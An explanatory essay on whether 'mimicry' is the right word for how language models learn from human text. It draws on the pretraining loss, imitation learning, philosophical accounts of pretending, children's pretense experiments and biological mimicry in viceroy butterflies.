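# Is "mimicry" the right word for how AI systems learn?

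## What is in dispute, and how do AI systems learn from human examples?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its makers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts human writing well. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Because these systems learn from human writing and produce text that reads like it, commentators often say that they mimic, imitate or parrot people. Others object to this description, though their reasons differ considerably.

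One objection to the word "mimicry" is that a mimic must be aware of its original, meaning the person, animal or thing it comes to resemble. This requirement can be called the awareness condition. An impressionist meets it by studying a politician's gestures before reproducing them. Without that study, on this view, the impressionist might resemble the politician but would not be mimicking them. A language model has never watched or met anyone, so by this rule it mimics no one.

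The philosopher Éloïse Boisseau reached a related conclusion by a different argument in a 2024 article, "Imitation and Large Language Models". According to the summary in a blog post, *Large Models and Coin Minting, Continued (Gemini 2.5 Pro Translated Version)*, she holds that the models do not themselves imitate, although their output is an imitation of human language, much as a mindless press can strike counterfeit coins. Her reason, on this account, is that an imitator needs some behaviour of its own to depart from. A parrot has such behaviour besides its talking, whereas a trained language model only outputs human language.

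Others think a resemblance caused by the original is enough. Mimicry "need not involve intelligence, or even agency", the philosopher Raphaël Millière wrote in *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2022). His example is the cuttlefish, whose eyes detect the shades of its surroundings and whose skin reproduces them. Millière describes this as finding the region of colour space that matches the context, and he thinks language models solve the same kind of matching problem when they continue a prompt in its own style. The definition in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) also doesn't require awareness, but it does require an audience whose reactions explain the resemblance.

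Another objection, separate from the one about awareness, is that some AI systems do things no human has done, so they can't be copying anyone.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is whether the word "mimicry" applies, which depends on what it means and on how the system came to resemble people. The second is how the system produces its output internally, which has to be settled by experiment. The third is what follows if the word does apply, such as whether a mimic can also understand what it writes or outperform the people it learned from.

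A mimic can have the trait it imitates. Schwitzgebel and Pober call language models mimics, yet they allow that a model might succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states that resemble human ones. The viceroy butterfly, which resembles the toxic monarch, would still be a mimic if it turned out to be toxic to some predators too. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes a firmer view, concluding that a model trained only on kind utterances would not express real kindness. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the model's workings, and training by prediction does not by itself establish it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro worries about critics who concede that a system has performed well but deny that the performance is evidence of anything, because they have already classed it as imitation.

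### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model to predict each piece of a very large body of text from the pieces before it. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recounts that legal scholars at the 2023 workshop mistook "pre-training" for preparing the data before any training began.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, punctuation included. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At the outset these probabilities are worthless, because the model's internal numbers, its weights, begin at random values. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability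 that the model gave it. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on:

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each token in the text, given the tokens before it.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses the example "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire". Suppose this sentence appears in a training text and "Shire" is a single token. Given the text before "Shire", the model assigns that word a probability of 0.2. The loss at this position, using natural logarithms, is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Later in training, the model assigns the same word a probability of 0.6, and the loss falls to −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A probability of 1 would reduce the loss to zero. A probability of 0.01 would raise it to about 4.61, so the loss is large when the model treats a word that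 the writer used as nearly impossible.

The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes the true token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.8 in the first case above and 0.4 in the second, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to the probability the model had given that token. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of tokens, usually averaging the corrections over many passages at a time.

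This loss bears on the word "mimic" because it is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people use each word, even where the more common word is a mistake. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 60 percent of writers continue with one word and 40 percent with another. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average loss of 0.98.

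Schwitzgebel and Pober say that pretraining selects only for similarity to human text. The model would have come out differently if people had written other texts about the same world, but not if they had written the same texts about a different world. Shanahan makes a similar point by comparing the Frodo sentence with a question about the first person on the Moon and a line from a nursery rhyme. To a reader, the three relate to truth in different ways, but the model does the same thing each time, which is to produce a likely continuation. Schwitzgebel and Pober grant that a model can still track the world indirectly, through texts that are mostly about real things.

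### What reaches the system in training

During pretraining, the model receives only sequences of tokens and corrections to its weights, which the training program computes from the model's errors. The texts may carry many traces of the people who wrote them, such as a regional spelling or a habit of argument, but the model cannot observe or question those people.

Pretraining differs in two ways from how a pupil learns by making an attempt, comparing it with the master's version and trying again. First, the model writes nothing during pretraining, because the text before each position is always the human author's and nobody draws words from the model's probabilities. Second, the training program makes the comparison with the true token outside the network whose weights it adjusts. The training procedure therefore treats the human text as a target, but whether anything in the resulting model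 does so is a separate question.

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey of how artificial agents learn from others, contrasts this with the situation of a child, who learns among other people and can come to understand them. The survey suggests that pretraining may not be "true imitation" in the psychologist Michael Tomasello's sense but emulation, in which the copier reproduces the result of an action by its own means. No experiment backs this possible explanation, but it fits pretraining in one respect. A finished text is a result that mostly omits the deletions, the false starts and the books consulted, so the model has to arrive at the words by some other route. The explanation fits less well in another respect, because the loss scores each token in its place, and the order in which a writer puts words down is part of the writer's method.

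Knowing the loss a model was trained on does not tell us how the model makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026) argues that people who call an AI "just" a next-token predictor confuse two levels of description. According to the essay, humans are also predictors, of their next piece of sensory data, at the level where the label fits an AI, and at the levels where the label does not fit humans, it does not fit the AI either. This comparison relies on a theory of the brain that not every neuroscientist accepts, but the distinction between how a system was trained and what it now does internally does not depend on the comparison.

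### "Imitation" as an engineering term

Engineers have their own use of the word "imitation", and it makes no mention of awareness. In imitation learning a developer records a demonstrator, say a driver, as a series of pairs: the situation s (the camera image, the speed of the car) and the action a that the driver took in it. The system then learns to give the driver's action a high probability in each situation. The plainest version is behavioural cloning, a term that engineers were using by 1995 for reconstructing an operator's skill from recorded traces of the operator at work. Its loss, where the actions are a set of distinct options, is:

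loss = − Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

This is the same loss as in pretraining, with the situation in place of the earlier tokens and the action in place of the next token. If the driver braked and the system had given braking a probability of 0.2, the penalty is again 1.61, and at 0.6 it is 0.51. For continuous quantities such as a steering angle, engineers often penalise the squared distance from the driver's choice, which is equivalent if the errors are assumed to follow a bell curve of fixed width.

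The formula does not refer to a driver, so the calculation would work the same way if the recorded pairs came from a thermostat.

Many machine learning terms have this sort of history. Cooper and colleagues explain that "learn" and "memorize" have technical definitions that share little with the human activities of the same name. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, but a model that can reproduce a passage had no such purpose, and its training treated that passage no differently from the many it cannot reproduce. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish an "objective", the mathematical function developers use in training, from a "goal", which is what the developers hope to get. A model whose training objective is to match human text need not have matching human text as an aim.

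An engineer who says a system learned by imitation isn't claiming that it was aware of anyone, so pointing out its lack of awareness doesn't refute her. But engineers' usage also can't settle what the ordinary word requires. A narrower doubt is whether predicting millions of authors at once amounts to imitating any of them, even where the two formulas are the same.

### From pretrained model to assistant

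After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet suited to conversation. Shanahan insists on distinguishing this bare model from the assistant that developers build around it. He imagines a simple question-answering system named BOT. Asked which country lies south of Rwanda, the bare model may fail to answer, because a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially likely pattern in print. Plays and film scripts, however, contain many questions and answers, labelled with the speakers' names. The developer therefore places a short script, hidden from the user, before the user's question. In the script, a person questions a clever and knowledgeable AI, so the most likely continuation is the AI's next line.

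Developers today do much of this work by post-training, which adjusts the pretrained model using chosen examples, human ratings or checked results. When they use example answers, the loss is typically the same as in pretraining, applied to a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

Training on ratings or checked results usually uses reinforcement learning. The system produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the simplest version, training minimises − R log p(a), where R is the reward and a is an action the system took. The logarithm is the same as before, but the action no longer comes from a demonstrator, so training can strengthen a behaviour that nobody ever showed. Self-play goes further by having the system play a game against copies of itself and rewarding it for winning, so the training material consists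 of games that no human has played.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that rewards for humanlike answers push a model further towards mimicry, while rewards for correct answers or for success at a task pull it away, so post-trained systems are no longer pure mimics. They still regard the patterns learned in pretraining as the main reason the output looks like human language at all. They add that their argument will no longer apply if developers some day train models mainly through direct engagement with the world. Their judgement depends on the relative influence of pretraining and later rewards, so it could change as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

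It also matters which system people mean. Gilestro counts five things called an "LLM" (large language model): the base model, the chat-tuned model, systems that add tools or act as agents, arrangements in which people and a model work together, and finished products that combine several of these. His claims about intelligence are strongest for the last three and barely apply to the base model. Someone who calls the base model a mimic may therefore not be disagreeing with someone who says a tool-using agent isn't one.

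### Four grades of awareness

"Aware" is as loose a word as "mimic". It can refer to at least four things, which have quite different requirements.

1. Carrying information about the original. Some state of the copier depends on what the original is like, as a footprint depends on the shoe.
2. Representing the original as something to be matched. The copier has an internal state that stands for the original and uses it as a target, as a painter does who looks back and forth between a canvas and the picture she is copying.
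3. Having access to the fact that one is copying. A forger has it. A person who has drifted into a friend's accent without noticing does not.
4. Conscious experience. There is something it is like to be the copier while it copies.

The items on the list do not follow a strict order. An animal might have experiences while it copies another and still have no access to the fact that it is copying.

A pretrained model plainly carries information about human text, since different text would have produced different weights. It is much less certain that the model represents the original text as a target, because the training program compares the model's output with that text. An assistant can produce the sentence "I was trained on human writing", but similar sentences occur in the training text and developers can also train for them, so the sentence by itself is weak evidence of access. Schwitzgebel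 and Pober claim that mimicry undercuts the usual inference from behaviour to consciousness, but they do not claim to have shown that consciousness is absent.

Awareness of an audience is different from awareness of the person being copied. Shanahan argues that a simple system like BOT does not know that a person is asking the question or will read the answer, which is a point about the audience. A student alone in a room can copy a dead novelist's style, fully aware of the novelist, without having any audience.

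What the awareness condition excludes depends heavily on which of the four a person has in mind. If it requires only that the copier carry information, it excludes almost nothing, because a viceroy's wing carries information about the monarch's. If it requires experience, nobody can say whether a language model is a mimic without first settling whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness to settle that with. The two requirements in between, that the copier have a target and that it have access to the fact that it is copying, are more promising, and most people who insist on awareness probably mean one of these.

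## Does the word "mimic" require awareness of what is copied?

People who hold that a mimic must be aware of its original can set out their case as a short argument:

1. To mimic something is to act so as to resemble it.
2. Nobody can act so as to resemble a thing without having that thing in view.
3. A trained system never has a person, or anything a person wrote, in view.
4. Therefore a trained system does not mimic people.

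Having something "in view" here means representing it as something to match. The argument is strongest on this reading because it doesn't depend on whether language models are conscious.

Chance resemblances and failed impressions both count in favour of requiring awareness. The psychologist Angeline Lillard (2001), in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, remarks that a person can talk just like the film star Lauren Bacall without having heard her. However close the likeness, such a person isn't mimicking Bacall, and the awareness condition explains this because she doesn't have Bacall in mind as a target. If an impressionist attempts Bacall but sounds like Marlene Dietrich, she has still done a bad impression of Bacall, and this seems to be because she had Bacall in mind.

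Neither case is decisive. Bacall's voice had no influence on the woman who has never heard it, so she isn't copying Bacall even in the broadest sense, that of having a feature because the original has it. Her case lacks both awareness and a causal connection, so it can't show which of them matters. A better test would keep the causal connection and remove the awareness. Suppose a girl who has never heard of Bacall picks up a husky drawl from an older sister who constantly does a Bacall impression. Most speakers would probably say that the girl is mimicking her sister, but it isn't absurd to add that she is unknowingly mimicking Bacall.

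A copying process can fall short of a standard that the copier knows nothing about. The loss in pretraining is one such standard.

### Testing the premises

The phrase "so as to resemble" can express a purpose or only a result. The argument works only if it expresses a purpose, but in ordinary English "mimic" often implies only the result. Merriam-Webster's senses for the verb include imitating closely, ridiculing by imitation, simulating, and resembling by biological mimicry. Of these, only ridicule clearly requires a mind. Doctors say that one disease mimics another when its symptoms could mislead a diagnosis. Pharmacologists say that a drug mimics a hormone when it acts on the same receptor, although the drug, like the disease, isn't trying to resemble anything.

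A defender can reply that these senses are extended from the human one, and claim only that a language model does not mimic in the way an impressionist does. That position is coherent, but it is a much smaller claim, since many people who call a language model a mimic are not comparing it to an impressionist.

Even when the mimic is a person, the word does not clearly imply awareness. "He was unconsciously mimicking her shrug" is an ordinary English sentence, but it would be a contradiction if awareness were part of what "mimic" means. "Pretend" does seem to require awareness, since "He was unconsciously pretending to shrug" is hard to make sense of.

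A copier can also have the wrong idea of the original, which is a problem for the premise that he must be aware of it. In *Pretending* (Austin, 1958), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines a party guest who is told to pretend to be a hyena. The guest tries to, but he behaves like a kangaroo, jumping about on his hind legs, boxing with his fists and fondling something in his pocket. Austin thinks no short answer can settle which animal the guest is pretending to be, and the same is true of which animal he is mimicking. He intends to copy a hyena, but his behaviour presumably derives from kangaroos he has seen or read about. If awareness were the whole test, the answer would have to be "a hyena", which leaves out most of what the other guests can see.

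A trained system can have an original in view when it is in use, so the claim that it never does is too sweeping. Suppose a woman pastes ten letters by her late grandfather into an assistant and asks for an eleventh in the same style. The model computes every word of its reply from an input that contains those letters, and different letters would have led to a different reply. Whether anything inside the model represents the letters as something to match is a question for experiments, but the case still differs from pretraining, in which the model writes nothing.

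### Mimicking and pretending

The idea that mimicking requires awareness probably gets much of its appeal from the related verb "pretend", which does require it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described pretending as a single action whose description has two layers. To describe a man pretending to be cross, one has to mention how cross people behave, and the man has to know how they behave in order to pretend. Ryle denied that this knowledge was a second, inner performance behind the visible one.

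Lillard's definition of pretending explicitly requires awareness. An animate pretender must intentionally project a mental representation onto some piece of reality, while being aware of both. A child who sits in a cardboard box and makes rowing movements may be pretending that the box is a boat. If she is only demonstrating how to row, or is mistaken about what boxes are for, she is not pretending, although the movements may be identical. *Against False Pretences* similarly argues that any plausible account of pretending involves an assumption that the facts are other than they are.

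Austin explains why awareness matters here. In what he calls the basic case, a pretender tries to give other people a false impression of himself, by a performance in their presence, in order to disguise how things really are. The performance can be real, but it must disguise something. In one of his examples, a man pretends to be cleaning the windows while he notes the valuables inside. He really does clean the windows, but he is still pretending because the cleaning covers up something else. To do this, he has to keep track of both what he is doing and how it will look.

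A person can mimic something without trying to hide what he is. Austin imagines two people trapped on a branch in the moonlight who decide to pretend to be owls. One gives a passable hoot, and the other pulls up his legs and hunches his shoulders to his ears. Both imitate an owl, but the one who only hoots is not pretending to be one, because he makes no attempt to hide that he is human. As Austin puts it, "mere imitation does not imply dissembling anything". He also lists "merely imitating or mimicking" among the things a person might be doing when he behaves like an angry man but is neither angry nor pretending to be.

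Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Austin in a paper of the same title, published alongside his. According to Steve Bayne's *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending* (2003), she thought no single basic case could cover the whole concept. She distinguished real pretending, which may involve an attempt to deceive, from mock performance, such as playing tennis without a ball when nobody is meant to be fooled. She also denied that a pretender has to be present and performing. A vegetarian could pretend to eat meat by having large deliveries of it sent to the door, and a calm person could pretend to be angry in a letter. The letter is the closest of these examples to a language model's output, since both consist only of words. But the letter-writer knows he is calm and wants his reader to think otherwise, and angry-sounding text from a model doesn't by itself show that the model has any comparable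 knowledge or intention.

These papers remove one reason for thinking that mimicry requires awareness. A pretender has to be aware of the facts because he is hiding them or setting them aside, and a mimic need not do either. But the papers do not show that mimicry is possible without awareness. Austin's hooting man plainly has owls in mind, and nearly everyone else in his examples has in mind what they are imitating.

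Even deliberate pretenders may reproduce more than they intend to. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, in *Psychological Science*, describes two experiments in which 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then tried to play as though they hadn't. They matched the number of guesses that real players need, as well as subtler patterns, such as how uncertainty affects decision time. It seems unlikely that many of them thought to copy this second pattern. They knew what they were pretending, but some of the details probably came from simulating how they would play if they didn't know the solution.

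### Moe the troll

Psychologists have tested when children come to see that pretending depends on what the pretender knows. Lillard (1993), in *Young children's conceptualization of pretense*, introduced children to a troll named Moe who hops like a kangaroo but has never seen one and doesn't know that kangaroos hop. The experimenter first asked whether Moe knows that kangaroos hop and whether he is hopping like one, to check that the child had accepted both facts. The experimenter then asked whether Moe is pretending to be a kangaroo, and "no" counted as the correct answer.

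Most four-year-olds say yes. In her 2001 review, Lillard pools results from several laboratories. Four-year-olds averaged 26 percent correct across 23 experiments, and five-year-olds averaged 46 percent across 11. The share of children who pass rises by about 15 percentage points with each year of age from four to eight. The children are not guessing, because a given child tends to get all four versions of the task right or all four wrong, and scores were stable when researchers repeated the test three weeks later (r = 0.88).

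In a replication reported in *The impact of fantasy and action on young children's understanding of pretence*, Sobel and Lillard (2001) tested 24 children aged between four years and five years four months. A troll doll ran "just like a cat", or swam like a crab, and the experimenter explained that it came from the land of the trolls and knew nothing of the animal. All the children answered the checking questions correctly, but they correctly said that the troll was not pretending to be the animal only 19 percent of the time. The figure rose to 32 percent when the troll acted like a fictional character such as the Lion King.

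Other versions change something about Moe's mind other than his knowledge. In one, he hops like a kangaroo but isn't trying to be one. In another, a character falls in the mud and gets up with stripes on his clothes, so he looks like a tiger without knowing it. Sobel (2023), in *Understanding pretense as causal inference*, reports that four-year-olds said the character was pretending in about 60 to 65 percent of their answers in studies of the first kind, and about 65 percent in the second. The mud version comes closest to testing the awareness condition.

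Some critics of the method suspect that children invent an intention for Moe because the story gives him no other reason to hop. To test this, Lillard and a colleague told four-year-olds that he was hopping because the pavement was hot. The children usually repeated this reason correctly, but on 87 percent of trials they still said he was pretending to be a rabbit. Other critics suspect that a hopping troll is more vivid than a statement about what he knows. But describing the action without showing it made no difference, and neither did showing Moe's thoughts in a bubble.

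A more serious objection is that children rarely meet anyone whose behaviour and knowledge conflict in this way, and that they do better when the conflict is removed. Aronson and Golomb (1999) used an alien who knew about jumping beans but not about grasshoppers. When he hopped, 56 percent of four-year-olds in one experiment and 63 percent in another said he was pretending to be a jumping bean. Lillard replies that the earlier questions repeatedly mentioned jumping beans, and that few of the children gave the alien's knowledge as their reason (25 percent in one experiment and none in the other). But Gottfried, Hickling and colleagues (2003), in *To be or not to be a galaprock*, concluded from their own three studies that children understand by age four that pretending requires knowledge.

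Sobel offers a way to reconcile these findings. People can't pretend to be a kangaroo without knowing about kangaroos, but that knowledge doesn't cause them to pretend. Young children find such enabling conditions hard to reason about, though four-year-olds do know that toys need batteries. Sobel put pictures of the animals on batteries and fitted the one showing the animal that Moe, the doll, knew about into a backpack on the doll. Asked about the animal Moe did not know, children answered correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when the pictures were on wooden dowels of the same size. This suggests that children struggle at least partly with how knowledge and pretending are connected, and that the standard task may understate what they can grasp.

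These experiments can't establish what "pretend" means, because the researchers had already decided that "no" was the right answer. The experiments measure how early children come to agree. The four-year-olds' answers don't prove that pretending requires no knowledge, either. Lillard and colleagues also found that three- and four-year-olds readily say that a spinning top pretends to be a ballerina, and few people would change their idea of pretending because of that.

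Moe's case is also hard to apply to mimicry because he has never met a kangaroo, and nothing in the story suggests that his hop came from one. He resembles kangaroos by chance, as the woman with the husky voice resembles Bacall. So if Moe isn't mimicking kangaroos, his ignorance may not be the reason. A language model's sentences, by contrast, resemble human sentences because it was trained on human sentences. A closer comparison would be a troll who grew up among kangaroos and picked up their hop without noticing. The question would also have to be whether he was mimicking them, since the experimenters asked about pretending.

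### Whose awareness counts?

Imitation leather is aware of nothing, but it is literally an imitation because somebody set out to make a material that looks like leather. If a factory developed a plastic for lining ponds and it happened to come out brown and finely creased, it would look like leather but would not be imitation leather, at least until someone began to sell it for handbags. Artefacts therefore meet the awareness condition, provided that the awareness can belong to the maker. Boisseau's comparison with counterfeit coins, which come from a mindless press, works in the same way. The verb "mimic" can work like the noun "imitation" here. A shop assistant may say that a polyester mimics silk, and nobody will suppose that she thinks the cloth has intentions.

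Many humanlike features of AI products fit this pattern easily. In 2025 the philosopher Henry Shevlin discussed such features under the name "anthropomimesis", which he defined as "the design and implementation of humanlike features in AI systems". *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) contrasts this with anthropomorphism, in which users perceive human qualities in a machine whether or not anyone put them there. A company that gives its chatbot a warm voice is responsible for that humanlike quality, whereas a child who becomes attached to a plain vacuum cleaner has supplied the humanlike qualities himself or herself. Axelsson and Shevlin separate the two because it may matter, perhaps even legally, who brought about a response that ends in harm.

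Designers choose a chatbot's voice and interface with people in mind, much as makers of imitation leather choose its grain with real leather in mind. Shevlin calls a system's anthropomimesis "weak" if the resemblance to people stops at such surface features, as in ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords and replied like a therapist. He calls products such as ChatGPT "robust" because they resemble human patterns of thought and behaviour much more closely. But most of that closer resemblance comes from pretraining, and it is less clear that anyone designed it in the same sense.

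An imitation can include features that nobody specifically intended to copy. Suppose a manufacturer makes imitation leather by pressing hot plastic against a real hide, and the plastic picks up a scar he never noticed. The result is still imitation leather, because he chose the hide and wanted the likeness. Pretraining is similar in this respect. Developers choose the text and the loss, and gradient descent, which makes small corrections to the model's weights, carries over countless features that no developer picked out, such as a common spelling mistake or a habit of apologising.

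AI developers may not share the manufacturer's purpose. He uses a hide as a mould because he wants his plastic to look like leather. A developer may want a system that answers questions or writes software, and may train it on human text because that text contains the answers and the software. The system's resemblance to human writers is then partly a means to that end and partly a by-product. Aims vary between developers and within a single company, which may want humanlike conversation from its assistant but not care whether its programming tools have humanlike habits.

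Shevlin's definition of anthropomimetic features leaves open whether designers must be aware of what they are copying. According to Axelsson and Shevlin, his 2025 paper treats these features as consciously designed, while their joint paper allows that designers may also build them in unconsciously and sets the question of intention aside. This matters little for robots, since anyone can check whether a robot has a nose or eyelashes and ask who decided to add them. But there is no list of the habits a model acquires from billions of sentences. If all of those habits count as "designed", the word requires very little awareness from the maker, and calling the system anthropomimetic means little more than that people built it and it turned out humanlike.

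The original argument also partly holds if the awareness is the maker's. A language model could then be called an imitation, or a product that mimics human writing as polyester mimics silk. But it wouldn't be a mimic in the sense that an impressionist is, because the developer's awareness of human writers is not the model's.

### Literal or figurative?

One could deal with all these cases by saying that "mimic" is a figure of speech when the subject is a machine. The most developed case against treating psychological verbs this way is the philosopher Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Some biologists write that plants, bacteria, fruit flies or single neurons decide, prefer or anticipate. Figdor argues that these verbs are generally literal and refer to the same capacities as when the subject is a person.

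Part of her evidence is that scientists carry mathematical models from people to other organisms. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, a quantity x represents the balance of evidence between two options and changes from moment to moment according to

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the average rate at which the evidence favours one option, dW is random noise and s is the strength of that noise. The decision comes when x reaches an upper or lower limit. When the evidence is weak, v is close to zero, so choices are slower and mistakes more frequent. Psychologists developed the model to explain human choices, and researchers later found that it also fits fruit flies choosing between concentrations of an odour. Figdor sees such discoveries as a reason to revise the old assumption that humans set the standard for what deciding is. She does not claim that a fly deliberates the way a person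 does about changing careers.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett defend the view she opposes. They argue that verbs such as "decide" make sense only of whole human beings and of creatures that behave sufficiently like them, and that saying a neuron decides is therefore confused rather than false. The step from equations to verbs also raises a difficulty. The same equation can describe a swinging weight and an electrical circuit, but the circuit does not swing. A shared model is good evidence of a shared pattern, but it takes more argument to show that the verb refers to that pattern.

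Figdor's method would give only limited support to calling language models mimics. In her best cases, scientists tested a model on people and then found that it also held elsewhere. The loss used in pretraining has not been tested this way as a model of how human mimics work. It does match the loss used in behavioural cloning, but pretraining and behavioural cloning are both engineering procedures. However, the case for "mimic" depends less on her method than the case for "decide" does, since biologists have long applied "mimic" to butterflies without implying anything about their minds.

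The computer scientist Drew McDermott, however, warned against naming part of a program after the ability its programmer hopes it will have. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), he called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead himself as well as his readers, because the name suggests that the procedure already does what he still has to demonstrate. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it something like G0034 instead, and then see whether he could convince anybody that G0034 performed some part of understanding.

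"Imitation learning" could be a wishful mnemonic for anyone who takes it to mean a pupil attending to a teacher. "Mimic" more often misleads in the opposite direction. People use it to suggest that a system does not understand what it writes, and that claim needs as much evidence as the programmer's claim that it does. McDermott's remedy of substituting a meaningless name, such as G0034, works for both words. One could still establish that the G0034 procedure makes a model's output resemble human text, and that human text causes the resemblance, but the name would give no reason to assume that the model is aware of anyone it copies or understands what it writes.

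## Does the biological definition of mimicry fit language models?

When biologists call a butterfly a mimic, they are making a claim about natural selection. Suppose a bird eats a monarch, which is toxic, falls ill, and then avoids orange butterflies with black veins. If a butterfly of another species happens to look slightly like a monarch, the bird is a little less likely to eat it. That butterfly is therefore more likely to leave offspring, which inherit its looks, and over many generations the resemblance improves. None of these butterflies needs to have seen a monarch or to know anything about its own wings.

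For about a century, biologists described the viceroy as a palatable butterfly that escapes predators by resembling an unpalatable one. They call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who proposed in 1862 that some butterflies in the Amazon protect themselves this way.

Behaviour can evolve in the same way. The gopher snake has no venom, but when it vibrates its tail in dry brush, it looks and sounds like a rattlesnake. *The multimodal display of rattlesnakes is a deterring signal* reports that a rattlesnake-like display frightened other animals, and frightened species from rattlesnake country more than species from elsewhere. Gopher snakes could exploit that fear, although the experiment did not test them. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* mentions that gopher snakes on two islands off southern California vibrate their tails less than mainland ones. Mimicry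 might fade if the islands have fewer predators to deter, but so might a defence that had nothing to do with rattlesnakes.

Biologists use the word "mimicry" even for things that are not alive. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer simulation in which digital prey could evolve to mimic the appearance of poisonous prey. No one would say these digital prey are aware of what they resemble.

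### Is the viceroy harmless?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober use the viceroy butterfly as their main example of a mimic. They say it is not toxic, which is a considerable simplification, though they add in a note that the case is probably more complex.

Ritland and Brower (1991), in *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, compared the viceroy with two butterflies it resembles, the monarch and its relative the queen. They pulled the wings off all three kinds and fed the bodies to red-winged blackbirds, which could then judge them only by taste (*Research Exposes Myth on Butterfly Coloring*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). The birds found viceroys as unpalatable as monarchs and more unpalatable than queens. Ritland and Brower concluded that the three species are Müllerian mimics, meaning that all are unpalatable and share a warning pattern. Each species benefits because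 a bird that has tried one tends to avoid the others.

Later work showed that the answer depends on where the viceroy lives. Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model queen*, surveyed eight sites in Florida. A surveyor caught about 37 queens an hour at the southern sites and about one every eight hours at the northern sites. Viceroys were common in both regions, but more common in the north (28 an hour, against 16 in the south), which is surprising if they depend on queens for protection.

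The northern viceroys had defences of their own. They contained more of the bitter compounds that viceroys get from willow leaves, which Walla (2019), in *A Tasty Florida Butterfly Turns Sour*, describes as chemical relatives of aspirin. The willows were chemically similar in both regions, so a difference in diet doesn't explain this. Prudic and colleagues then offered viceroys to praying mantises. The mantises learned to avoid northern viceroys after 4 trials on average and southern ones after about 10. They kept avoiding the northern viceroys for 15 days and the southern ones for 6.

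Prudic and colleagues suggest that viceroys began as Batesian mimics and evolved their own chemical defence where queens were too scarce to protect them. The evidence for this history is indirect. It is mainly a correlation across eight sites, and birds might not react as mantises do. Still, for philosophers who need an example of a harmless mimic, a viceroy from southern Florida is probably better than viceroys in general.

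### The definition

Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition involves a mimic, an original and a receiver. (Biologists call the original the "model", which is confusing when the mimic may be a language model.) The original has an observable feature, S1, which normally indicates another feature, F. The mimic has an observable feature, S2, that resembles S1. It counts as a mimic if S2 resembles S1 because of how a receiver, who treats S1 as a sign of F, reacts to the resemblance.

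| Mimic | Original | S1 and S2 | F | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viceroy | Monarch | Orange and black wings | Toxicity | Predator |
| Gopher snake | Rattlesnake | Vibrating tail | Venomous bite | Predator |
| Street mime | Depressed person | Gait | Depression | Passer-by |
| Talking toy | English speaker | The sound "hello" | Intention to greet | Child |

A mimic doesn't have to fool anyone. When a mime walks like a depressed person, passers-by know he isn't depressed, and they laugh at him as they wouldn't at someone who was. But he walks that way because of how they will react, and they wouldn't find it funny if they didn't associate the gait with depression. The receiver also doesn't have to be a separate party. Someone who does an impression alone, for his own amusement, is both the mimic and the receiver.

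The mimic may have F as well. What matters is that its resemblance to the original explains S2 better than F does.

Imitation counts as mimicry only if someone's reaction explains the copying. A woman who crosses a stream by stepping on the same stones as the man in front of her imitates him, but she does it to keep her feet dry, and nobody's reaction explains her choice of stones. There must also be a gap between S1 and F. A person who holds up three fingers because someone else did has only copied a gesture. But if three fingers are the sign of a club he doesn't belong to, and he holds them up to get past the doorkeeper, he has mimicked a member.

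This definition is stricter than ordinary English, where one can say that the woman mimicked the man's steps, but looser than those of biologists who require a mimic to deceive its receiver. *Mimicry for all modalities* (2016) also drops the deception requirement, and its definition covers resemblance produced by any mechanism. It does, however, require that the receiver's reaction give the mimic a selective benefit, as when a bird spares a butterfly. Toys and computer programs do not reproduce, so they cannot gain such a benefit. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), an earlier statement of Schwitzgebel and Pober's position, includes them by allowing that the feature may be "selected or designed" to resemble the original. The extension is reasonable, but it means that the designer's reasons must explain the resemblance, as predators' reactions do for the butterfly.

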